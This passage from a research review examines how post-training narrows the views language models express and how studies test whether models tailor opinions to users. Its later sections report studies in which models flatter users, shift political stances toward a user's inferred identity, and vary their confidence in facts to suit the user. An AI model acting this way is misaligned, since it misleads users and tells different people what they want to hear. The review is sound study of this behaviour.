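where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction after the sum sign is the chance that none of m − 1 other arguments, drawn at random, matches argument i.

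Suppose three of five essays on car-free streets argue from cleaner air, one argues from children's safety, and one opposes expansion because of deliveries. With m at 5, the sample is the whole group and only the safety and delivery essays have no match, so the rate of unique essays is 2/5, or 0.40. With m at 3, a clean-air essay also counts as unique if the other two essays drawn are the safety and delivery ones, which is one of six possible pairs. The rate is then (2 + 3 × 1/6) / 5, or 0.50. Smaller samples make the same essays look more original, so Kim and colleagues used the same m for people and models in each debate, up to five.

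In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to be sterile. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, while others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between societies.

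#### What the 3.4% compares

The 3.4% measures how much different models agree, not how often a single model repeats itself. Kim and colleagues sampled each model several times per debate and then chose one representative main argument for it, so the models' group in each debate contains five arguments, one per model.

Using one representative argument per model can hide much of the variation among that model's essays. Suppose each of five models argues from cleaner air in 60% of its essays and otherwise makes an argument that no other essay makes. The representative argument is cleaner air for all five models, so the unique rate is zero. If the group contained one randomly chosen essay from each model instead, the expected unique rate would be about 42%. The human group consists of individual essays, so some of the gap between 65.3% and 3.4% may come from this difference in method.

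The unique rate can be low even when the models' arguments differ. If three models share an argument for car-free streets and two share an argument against them, every argument has a match and the rate is zero. A tester should also report the size of the largest matching group, which would be three here and five if all five models gave the same argument.

The human rate is probably higher than it would be for the general public, because editors invited the writers and presumably wanted them to differ. The models may also have seen some of the older debates in training. Kim and colleagues checked the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, some of which appeared after the training data for three of the models ended. The gap was still large (84.0% for people and 35.6% for models), though six forums is a small sample.

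### Side, strength and reasons

Two essays can take the same side for different reasons, or take opposite sides but only weakly. Kim and colleagues scored which side was taken and how strongly it was taken as separate measures for 97 debates with two clear sides.

| Essays in two-sided debates | People | Models, plain condition |
|---|---|---|
| Support the proposition | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Oppose it | 43.1% | 34.5% |
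| Neutral | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| Take a strong stance either way | 76.1% | 63.4% |

Pooled across all 97 debates, the models' answers are divided between sides almost as evenly as the people's. A model could produce these shares even if it always took the same side on a given question.

The gap in strength is larger than the gap in sides, but its measurement is rougher. One of the researchers independently labelled 20 essays and agreed with the automatic labels on only 70% of them.

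To compare the reasons given for an argument, Kim and colleagues looked at 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. They extracted the supporting points from each essay and again calculated the unique rate, which was 41.0% for people and 9.1% for models. People more often supported an argument with a specific case or measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, while models relied on unnamed research and general principles.

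Giving a model someone else's position made its supporting points only a little more varied. When one model wrote on behalf of different people, an average of 18.4% of its supporting points were unique. Chatbot-written letters from residents on both sides of a city's car-free streets debate could therefore repeat a small set of reasons.

### Asking for varied answers

When Kim and colleagues asked models for variety in their diversified condition, the share of unique main arguments rose to 45% for GPT, 53% for Minimax, 58% for Claude and 63% for DeepSeek. Gemini reached 82%, above the human share of 65.3%. The models also balanced the two sides better, supporting the proposition in 49.6% of essays, but only 66.4% of their essays took a strong stance.

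The models' varied arguments covered only about half of the distinct arguments people had made, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. Depending on the model, between 47.6% and 60.3% of the varied arguments matched something a human writer had said. The rest may still be reasonable, since about five writers can't cover every argument on a topic. But a tester who reported only uniqueness would rank Gemini far ahead of Claude, even though Gemini covered only about five percentage points more of the human arguments.

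This variety also appears within a single reply, where the model's earlier essays are in context and it can avoid repeating them. When two users each ask for one essay in separate conversations, the model writes each essay without access to the other.

### One long answer instead of several short ones

A model can give everyone the same answer and still present several views within it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) argues that this is mostly what post-training does. In this account, a pretrained model spreads information across many short answers, some of them useless. Post-training removes the useless ones and combines the rest into one longer answer. The answers then differ less from each other, which looks like homogenization, but each contains more variety.

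One study compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, on 434 short questions about controversial topics, with five answers to each. The chat model's answers were about eleven times as long. Word overlap between answers to the same question was 0.17 for the pretrained model and 0.36 for the chat model. GPT-4 then labelled the stance of each answer as yes, no, both or other. Most of the pretrained model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's labels also varied less across the five answers.

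Lake and colleagues used another 50 open-ended questions to check whether chat answers had lost useful content found in pretrained answers. When a pretrained answer contained material missing from the chat answer, GPT-4 tended to rate the pretrained answer as unhelpful.

This is good evidence that a fall in variety between answers can overstate the loss, but it doesn't settle what happens to minority views. A judge that rates an unusual opinion as unhelpful would count its disappearance as an improvement. The labelling instructions in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* define "both" as giving information from the positive and the negative perspective, but set no minimum for either. An answer with five paragraphs supporting car-free streets and one sentence opposing them could be labelled "both". Some of the questions also have factual answers, such as whether people can inherit genes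 for talent.

The shift toward two-sided answers also depends on the request. The newer models in Kim and colleagues' study took a side in over 90% of their essays on two-sided debates. People who use a chatbot to draft an opinion piece may therefore get the same view repeatedly, without the range of views a two-sided answer would include.

#### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many views a single answer represents by asking the people who hold them. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three of 60 questions, wrote their own view on each, and rated how well answers from eight models represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Participants also voted on whether they agreed with statements by at least ten others.

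An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group stands for one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x, then

coverage = number of viewpoints in W(x) that the answer covers / total number of viewpoints in W(x)

and the OvertonScore is the average over questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six viewpoints. An answer that satisfied only supporters of stricter laws (61% of people) and one mixed group (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, on the first version and about 0.66 on the second.

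The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. An answer that satisfied one group per question would have scored 0.169, so the real answers satisfied a little over twice as many groups. That supports Lake and colleagues' point that one answer can serve several views, but the answers still left most viewpoints uncovered. The weighted scores averaged 0.48. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher.

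A low score doesn't always mean that an answer left a view out. If an answer gave one fair sentence to each of six positions, every group might rate it 3, and its score would be zero. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the weighted scores are also weak because people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer speaks for them.

The groups can also be tiny, since only about 60 people rated each question. A poster for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* shows a question on carbon emissions with three groups of 49, 3 and 8 people. The unweighted score counts the group of three, who wanted regulation balanced against economic impact, as much as the group of 49, who wanted strict rules.

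Range differs from neutrality, since a bland centrist answer can look neutral and represent hardly anyone's views. For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared range scores on 15 questions with an earlier study's ratings of how politically slanted people found the answers. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between range and neutrality was −0.41, which could easily arise by chance with only seven models.

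OvertonBench can't show whether post-training increased the range of views within answers, because it includes no pretrained models. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones. Repeating the human study for every new model would be expensive, so the benchmark also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. The model ranking based on these predictions closely matched the one based on human ratings (rank correlation 0.88).

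#### PluralEval

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) introduced PluralEval in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. The benchmark compares a model's answers with opinions extracted from about 1,200 Reddit discussions, in communities devoted to economics, politics and judging people's behaviour in personal conflicts. The researchers found that a model's answer covers fewer of the crowd's opinions once the user has revealed a belief.

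This makes Lake and colleagues' account less reassuring. If the variety of opinions now appears within a single long answer, a resident who mentions loving car-free streets may lose the part of the answer that disagrees. Models also become worse at judging which opinions are popular. Mundada and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of opinions from the discussions of personal conflicts and asked which had more votes. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief.

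The model that matched answers to opinions agreed with human raters on only 80% of 100 test pairs, so its matches call for some caution. Most of its errors came from accepting a subtly different opinion on the same topic as a match. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all models alike, so comparisons between them still hold. But it could overstate the range of opinions in long answers that touch on many topics, and the range of those answers is what is in dispute.

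The two benchmarks also define the range of reasonable views differently, so a score of 0.4 on one would not mean the same as 0.4 on the other. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its data collection captures. OvertonBench relies on a sample of Americans who judge whether an answer represents them. PluralEval relies on Reddit users, who are not typical of any public, but whose unprompted arguments may include some that nobody would write in a short survey response.

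### Where variety falls during post-training

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much repeated answers varied in meaning after each stage of post-training in three lines of Olmo 3, which helps show where any narrowing occurs. Two of the lines went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. The third went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

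| Line of models | Fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons step by step | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The first two lines lost variety at different stages but ended with about the same amount of it. The reasoning line learned from examples written by two other models, and most of its loss came at that stage. The direct-answer line learned from more sources, so it had more variety left for preference optimization to remove. Its 38% loss includes a partial recovery, because its fine-tuning began from the reasoning line's model, which had already lost variety.

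The third line kept nearly all its variety, but its models solved about 50–61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the reasoning line. Turning off step-by-step reasoning in the finished reasoning models did not restore their variety.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested Lake and colleagues' claim that the lost variety was mostly junk. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity among correct answers only. If the fall in diversity came entirely from removing mistakes, correct answers should have remained as varied as before. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the fall persisted among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% in maths, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another. They conclude that the fall reflects both fewer mistakes and less variety among correct answers, in proportions that depend on the task. This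 filter doesn't work on contested questions, which have no correct answers to keep, and the researchers say their measures cannot identify which perspectives disappeared.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked pretrained and post-trained models from eight open families about the best way to tackle climate change. They used 64 versions of the question, put each to the models 50 times, and sorted the solutions the models mentioned into 48 topics. Post-training made models more likely to mention renewable energy and less likely to mention nuclear energy, social and political approaches, or alternative economic systems.

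The largest shift was for renewable energy, whose odds of appearing were about 45 times as high in large post-trained models as in small pretrained ones. If a pretrained model mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers, the same shift in odds would raise that to about 83%, or about eight times as often. On homelessness and poverty, post-training made universal basic income and retraining more common, and reform of landlords' practices and of pensions less common.

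The example prompt that Peter and colleagues give asks for a one-sentence answer, which leaves no room to combine several views. Their results therefore show which solutions a model chooses when it has to be brief. Leaving out some solutions may be justified, but informed people disagree about judgments such as preferring technical solutions to political ones.

Part of the explanation may be what evaluators reward. Kim and colleagues gave six automatic evaluators, including two reward models built from human preferences, pairs of essays in which one made a shared main argument and the other a unique one. All six favoured the shared argument. When people had written the essays, they did so in 59–75% of debates, although one of those results was not statistically significant. Training a model to score well with such evaluators would push it toward common arguments. Common arguments may also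 be better on average, and the study did not set out to measure quality.

### Whether switching models helps

A person who suspects that a chatbot always gives the same view can ask a different chatbot, but whether this helps depends on how alike the models are on contested questions. Much of the research on similarity between models, such as the Artificial Hivemind paper, concerns creative requests, so it should be kept separate from the evidence on opinions.

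#### Evidence on opinions

OvertonBench suggests that consulting several models helps somewhat. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models satisfied its holders, the score was 0.687, compared with at most 0.41 for a single model. A resident would have to read eight answers to get this benefit and would still miss nearly a third of viewpoints. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from using different models, because eight answers from the same model might also cover more viewpoints than a single answer.

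The diversified essays show a similar pattern. Together, the five models covered 73.9% of the human arguments in the New York Times debates. They covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those made by one person. Switching models is therefore less likely to help someone find an unusual argument than a common one.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) studies the stances themselves. It defines an issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue, whether for, neutral or against. To measure this, it combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on real requests for writing help, which gives 2,490,576 prompts. The design is close to ideal for detecting one repeated view because it scores stance separately for each issue and varies the wording thousands of times.

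*IssueBench* tested eight models from four families and found that their biases were "remarkably similar across models". On a subset of issues, all eight were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters in the US than to those of Republican voters. A user who switched between these models would often get the same slant. Not every shared slant is a fault, since its issues include some on which the researchers would want models to take a consistent stance.

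The templates may distort the size of some slants. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) found that prompts written entirely by a language model were as realistic as templated ones and gave more accurate estimates of stance.

Models differ in the range of views they will express. *POW* (2025) used tasks that draw out political positions indirectly to map each model's range. Some providers' models covered a wider range than others', but most could not articulate the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Peter and colleagues also found differences in the solutions models mentioned. Fast, cheap models from leading developers mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more than the open post-trained models did, but were at least as likely to leave out alternative economic systems. Switching models could therefore give a user one missing option but not another.

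#### Evidence on word choice and creativity

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problems of embeddings and automatic judges by asking models for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of responses, and the top answer's median share across all categories was 58%. When asked to pick a word, models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

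Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using the first answers that American students gave in an older study. The top answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among people, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. A notable exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named their own, an answer the models almost never gave.

These percentages mix variation in each model's repeated answers with differences between models. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. For example, a user who asks a different model to name a tree will almost always still get an oak.

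Naming a tree doesn't express a political opinion, so the census is evidence about default word choice, but it also helps show where in training convergence begins. In three open model families with published training stages, supervised fine-tuning moved answers furthest toward the common choice. For the largest of these models, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23% to 54% at that stage and barely changed afterwards. The pretrained version had already ranked that answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

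Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, asked whether models are growing more alike. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model took a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of ten common objects, and answered the 100 open-ended requests from the Artificial Hivemind paper. They measured the embedding distance between answers from different providers' models released around the same time. On the uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

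The decline appeared in all 1,000 reruns of the analysis with different selections of models, so it probably doesn't depend on a few particular models. A change in format could still explain it, because format also affects embedding distances. Each model answered each prompt only once, so differences between models can't be separated from variation in how the same model answers a repeated prompt.

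Parikh's exact-match results are less uniform over the same period. Later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional words than earlier ones. Claude models also shifted this way until several fifth-generation releases moved back toward less common answers. After separating small models from flagships, Parikh found no clear trend across the six major providers.

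## Testing whether different users get different views

A model's default answer is the one it gives without any information about the user. Many users have mentioned their politics, or the chatbot has stored notes from their earlier sessions, and they may get a different view. A tester can check for this by asking one question under several user contexts and seeing whether the answers differ by more than chance.

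### The paired design

In a paired design, the tester keeps the question the same word for word, changes only the user context, and collects many answers under each context, each in a new conversation. Suppose a tester describes two residents to a model, one conservative and one progressive, and asks 50 times on behalf of each whether the city should expand car-free streets. The model argues for expansion in 60% of its answers to the conservative and 80% of its answers to the progressive. The standard error of the gap between two shares is

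√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where n is the number of answers per resident. Here it is about 0.09, so the true gap is probably between 2 and 38 percentage points. With 10 answers per resident the standard error would be 0.2, and chance could easily produce a gap of 20 points. For scores without a simple formula, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two residents many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones.

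If the 20-point gap is real and the two residents represent equally common kinds of user, across-user variation on this question is the square of half the gap, or 0.01. The tester should calculate this for each question before averaging. A model might move toward the conservative's view on car-free streets and away from it by the same amount on holiday lets. The average shift would then be zero, even though the two residents heard different views on both questions.

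A control with no user context shows which resident the model moved toward. A second control, with irrelevant context of similar length, shows whether any extra text has the same effect.

User context comes in several kinds, and models can respond to them differently.

| Kind of context | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit identity | "I'm a conservative." |
| Stated opinion | "These street closures are ruining local shops." |
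| Memory | A stored note that the user opposes gun control |
| Inferred ideology | The user never mentions politics but asks for help with a speech to a hunting club |
| Multi-turn history | Ten messages in which the user gradually explains their views |

These kinds overlap, since a memory can contain an opinion and a long conversation gives a model more to infer from. A study that uses one kind can't show how a model will respond to another.

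### Separating identity from opinion

The clearest evidence for this comes from Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They turned 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy into short, neutral news items, each with evidence for a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. Thirteen models wrote comments of up to 200 words on each item under four conditions: the item alone, with a description of the user, with an opinion from the user, and with both.

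The descriptions covered nine political groups identified by Pew, from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". The opinions were first-person arguments for one side that revealed nothing else about the speaker. Three language models, two of them also among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The shift is the score in a condition minus the score for the news item alone.

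The user's identity alone moved all 13 models toward the position they associated with the user's group. The gap between the rightward and leftward shifts ranged from 4.0 to 15.8 points. For two users at opposite ends of the gap, the across-user variance would be 4 at the smallest gap and about 62 at the largest, where the maximum on this scale is 100.

Models that responded more strongly to identity tended to respond more weakly to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76).

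| Model | Right–left gap from identity | Right–left gap from opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi leaned left when the user expressed a right-leaning opinion and right when the user expressed a left-leaning one. A test that used only stated opinions would show no flattery in Kimi, even though Kimi responded more to the user's identity than any other model did.

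When users supplied both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, compared with 6.6 to 10.5 points if the two separate shifts were added. When the two conflicted, identity sometimes had the larger effect. For a user described as a committed conservative who expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and gpt-oss-120b still moved about 7 points to the right, so they responded to the stereotype rather than to what the person had said.

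#### Shifts that are harder to notice

The judges also looked for visible signs of bias. Structural bias means treating one position as the only defensible one, and selection bias means leaving out one side's facts or arguments.

| Condition | Structural bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| News item alone | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Identity and opinion | 49% | 39% |

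Identity raised both rates by about 60% as much as an opinion did. Many comments that leaned toward a user's group therefore still looked balanced. A resident who reads only one of these comments is unlikely to notice the lean, especially if they never gave the model an opinion to agree with.

#### How far to trust the sizes

Fu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 or the lowest value available, which removes nearly all variation between repeats. Their results show that user context changes a model's most likely answer, but not how large the change is compared with the variation one user would see across repeats. A low temperature can exaggerate small differences. If the probability of a one-word answer being "yes" is 51% for one user and 49% for another, the model will give them opposite answers every time at temperature 0. In longer answers, sampling at a higher temperature might add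 variation in either direction.

The scores are also uncertain. For 100 comments written with both an identity and an opinion, the correlation between the judges' average score and human ratings was 0.626, so the judges' scores account for only about 39% of the variation in human ratings. The judges also agreed with each other least in this condition. The direction of the identity effect is convincing because it was the same in every model, but the exact sizes and the ranking of models are less certain.

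The prompt may also have encouraged tailoring. It told models they were writing for a user, described the user's background, and forbade them to mention it. A chatbot might use the same facts less if they came up in passing.

### When the default is already tailored

A single sentence about the user can change a model's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no user context, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Claiming to be an academic studying AI changed the share by at most 5 percentage points.

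The models may have moved less for the progressive because they already treated the default asker as one. On 30 of the questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the option Democrats favour in 75% of cases with no user context, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. Asked to describe the default asker, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. A prompt without user context may therefore not be neutral, though models can be wrong about the causes of their own answers, so this doesn't prove that they were accommodating an imagined academic.

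The safest quantity to report is the gap between the model's answers in two opposite contexts, because it doesn't depend on the model's default answer. The size of the shift toward each side depends on that default, because a model that already leans left has little room to move further left.

The cue in this experiment, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", is slightly ambiguous because a model could interpret it as a request to answer from a conservative Republican's perspective. Some of the large shift might then come from following instructions instead of flattering the user.

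### Conversations that reveal a user's politics

People usually reveal their politics less abruptly. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, using five kinds of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and a condition with no user context. On abortion, the user gradually described their position over several messages, then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Each system had 50 conversations with each kind of user, so chance variation between answers matters much less than in a study with one answer per user.

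Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Answers that took no position, including those that only described both sides, formed a separate category.

| System | Answers with no position | Average stance, lowest to highest by kind of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
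| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 usually took a position and moved it toward the user's. Gemma never took one. Claude usually didn't either, but it took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and only 3% of its answers to everyone else. If Timoneda had scored every answer without a position as 5, Claude and Gemma would both have appeared consistently centrist, and the scores would have hidden that Claude took positions more often with strongly conservative users.

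The stance ranges for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are based only on the minority of answers that took a position, so they may partly reflect which conversations produced those answers. But a user can also learn a model's view before asking for it. DeepSeek declined most of the direct questions, but its replies just before them, to the last message in which users described their own position, averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

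How much the systems adapted to the user depended heavily on the topic. All six moved toward the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change, where the expected answer was the scientific consensus, average scores from four of the systems differed by less than 0.2 points between strong sceptics and people who strongly accepted the evidence. So these systems can adapt to a user but often don't on questions with a settled answer. Contested questions fall between these two cases, and the systems differed most on them.

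#### The pandering audit

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok using more natural conversations. Language models played users with different politics, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots but never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user's politics. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

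The two ends of that range support different conclusions. If any movement toward the user counts as convergence, a chatbot that drifted at random would converge in about half of its conversations, so 90% is far above chance but 60% is only a little above it. The rate also counts only how often a chatbot moved toward the user, so small shifts could produce the same figure as large ones.

*AI Pandering* covers both contested questions, such as how many immigrants a country should admit, and largely factual ones, such as whether a vaccine is safe. A model that varies its confidence in a fact to suit the user is making an error, even if one values a diversity of views.

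#### Grok in public threads

On the social network X, people call on Grok in public threads, often to check a claim or settle an argument. *Grok in the Wild* (2026) found that users' interests, including their political leanings, help explain what role Grok plays in its replies. But a difference in role doesn't establish a difference in stance, since Grok could act as a fact-checker for one user and an advocate for another and still give both the same conclusion. Earlier posts by other people in a thread are also part of the context, so two users who ask the same question in different threads aren't a matched pair.

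Experiments can separate the effect of a user's politics from the effect of the position they defend. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had four Qwen and Llama models debate simulated users, varying the users' politics and position separately. When users defended a progressive position, the models accepted the final argument of left-wing users 80% of the time and of radical-right users 46%. When users defended a conservative position, the figures were 37% and 11%.

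Flattery can't easily explain this pattern, since a model that agreed with everyone would accept both users' arguments equally often. But the users gave different reasons for the same position. A left-wing user might oppose a tax because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state. The models may have been responding to the reasons rather than to the users.

### Memory and real conversation histories

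Stored memory is harder to test because an outsider doesn't control what the product saves. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, created one ChatGPT user with Republican views and one with Democratic views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. ChatGPT saved nothing when they repeated statements of these views up to ten times, so they discussed each topic with it until it saved a note. It saved the Democratic user's support for diversity programmes at the first attempt. After 20 messages against those programmes, it still hadn't saved the Republican user's opposition, and the researchers had to tell it directly to remember. ChatGPT may therefore save more about one user than another, even if both reveal the same amount about themselves.

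They then asked each user's ChatGPT eight questions, such as how to improve America or whether voter registration should be necessary. They repeated the test with the views entered as custom instructions, a setting where users describe themselves, and separately with no user information. Most suggestions overlapped, but the reasons and wording often followed the user's politics. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended securing borders if the custom instructions were Republican and acting on climate change if they were Democratic.

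The study mostly collected one answer per question and user, so it can't separate these differences from the variation between repeated answers to the same question for the same user. For example, answers for the Republican user with memory shared 24% of their distinct words with answers for the Democratic user with memory, and 23% with answers for the same Republican user with custom instructions. By this measure, changing the user's politics made no more difference than switching from memory to custom instructions.

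#### Two weeks of real use

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversation histories instead of invented users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then gave models either a student's full history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. In each conflict, Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

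| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more sycophantic with full histories, but it also became 15 points more sycophantic in the irrelevant-context control, which used unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student. Much of the increase may therefore have had little to do with who the user was.

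Sycophancy increases variation across users only when they want to hear different things, and it can otherwise make the answers they get more alike. For example, everyone who asks "Was I wrong?" would presumably prefer the same answer. If memory raises GPT 4.1 Mini's rate of sycophantic answers from 73% to 89%, the variance of that yes-or-no outcome falls from about 0.20 to 0.10.

Politics gave a different result. The students rated how closely explanations of US policies matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the models the conversation history made no significant difference overall. But when a model could infer a student's politics correctly, students rated the match about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer than when it couldn't. Claude described students' politics at least somewhat accurately for 45% of them, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71%.

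### Why the results differ

A tester could conclude that Gemma 4 31B is either unmoved by its users or highly responsive to them, depending on the task. Timoneda found that the model never took a position on abortion, while Fu and colleagues found that a user's identity significantly changed its comments on the news. The model evidently gives opinions on economic news items but withholds them when asked directly about abortion.

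The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times in which chatbots on average steered simulated partisans away from extreme beliefs, even when the chatbots had been given information about the partisans' leanings. This can be consistent with the finding that chatbots move toward their users, because a chatbot's answer can shift toward a user's view and still be less extreme than that view. For example, GPT-5.5's average stance on abortion was 6.8 with no user context and 4.8 for strong conservatives, which is two points closer to their side but still well short of a total ban.

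The gap between DeepSeek's replies to strong conservatives and strong liberals roughly tripled between the first and last of the user's four statements about abortion. The statements also became more forceful, so the longer conversation may not be the only cause. Most real conversations contain far weaker cues. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations, and users in the political ones mostly wanted information or help with a text and stated opinions much less often. Experiments in which every user announces their politics therefore show what a model can do with a cue, but probably overstate how often it gets one in a single conversation. Stored memory could make cues more common by carrying one remark into many later conversations.

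Kelley and Riedl (*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, 2026) tested advice on conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking. Adding an invented user profile made models more emotionally supportive but didn't significantly change whether they held the person responsible. Jain and colleagues found large changes with memory profiles, but their prompt told the models to personalize their answers. They suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user.

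### When answers should differ

A paired design can show that answers differ between users, but not whether they should differ. Four behaviours could produce the same gap between users' answers about car-free streets, and each needs a different follow-up test.

| Behaviour | Example | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Following a requested perspective | A user asks for the shopkeepers' case and gets it | Have users with opposite politics make the same request |
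| Using a relevant personal fact | A user with limited mobility hears about exemptions for disabled drivers | Replace the fact with an irrelevant one |
| Stereotyping | A user who mentions being conservative gets a case against expansion | Have the user state a view that conflicts with the label |
| Flattery | A user who dislikes the scheme hears that it is a bad idea | Attribute the same opinion to somebody else |

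Steerable pluralism requires a model to present the view a user requests, and the model should do this equally well for everyone. A progressive councillor preparing for a debate should get as strong a version of the shopkeepers' case as a shopkeeper would.

Personal facts are the most difficult category because people partly disagree about which ones are relevant. Limited mobility is clearly relevant to whether a street closure will affect someone. Being conservative predicts what someone thinks about the closure but isn't a reason for or against it. A sensible rule is to let a fact change the answer only if the model could openly cite it as a reason. Under this rule, the model could say "Because you use a wheelchair, check where the drop-off points will be," but not "Because you vote conservative, the scheme is a bad idea."

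Flattery can also look like learning from a user. If a shopkeeper tells a model that deliveries have become impossible, the model may be right to give deliveries more weight. But if it gives them less weight when the shopkeeper says the same about a neighbour's shop, it is responding to the speaker as well as to the information. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than with the same kind of belief attributed to a third person.

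### What developers say they want

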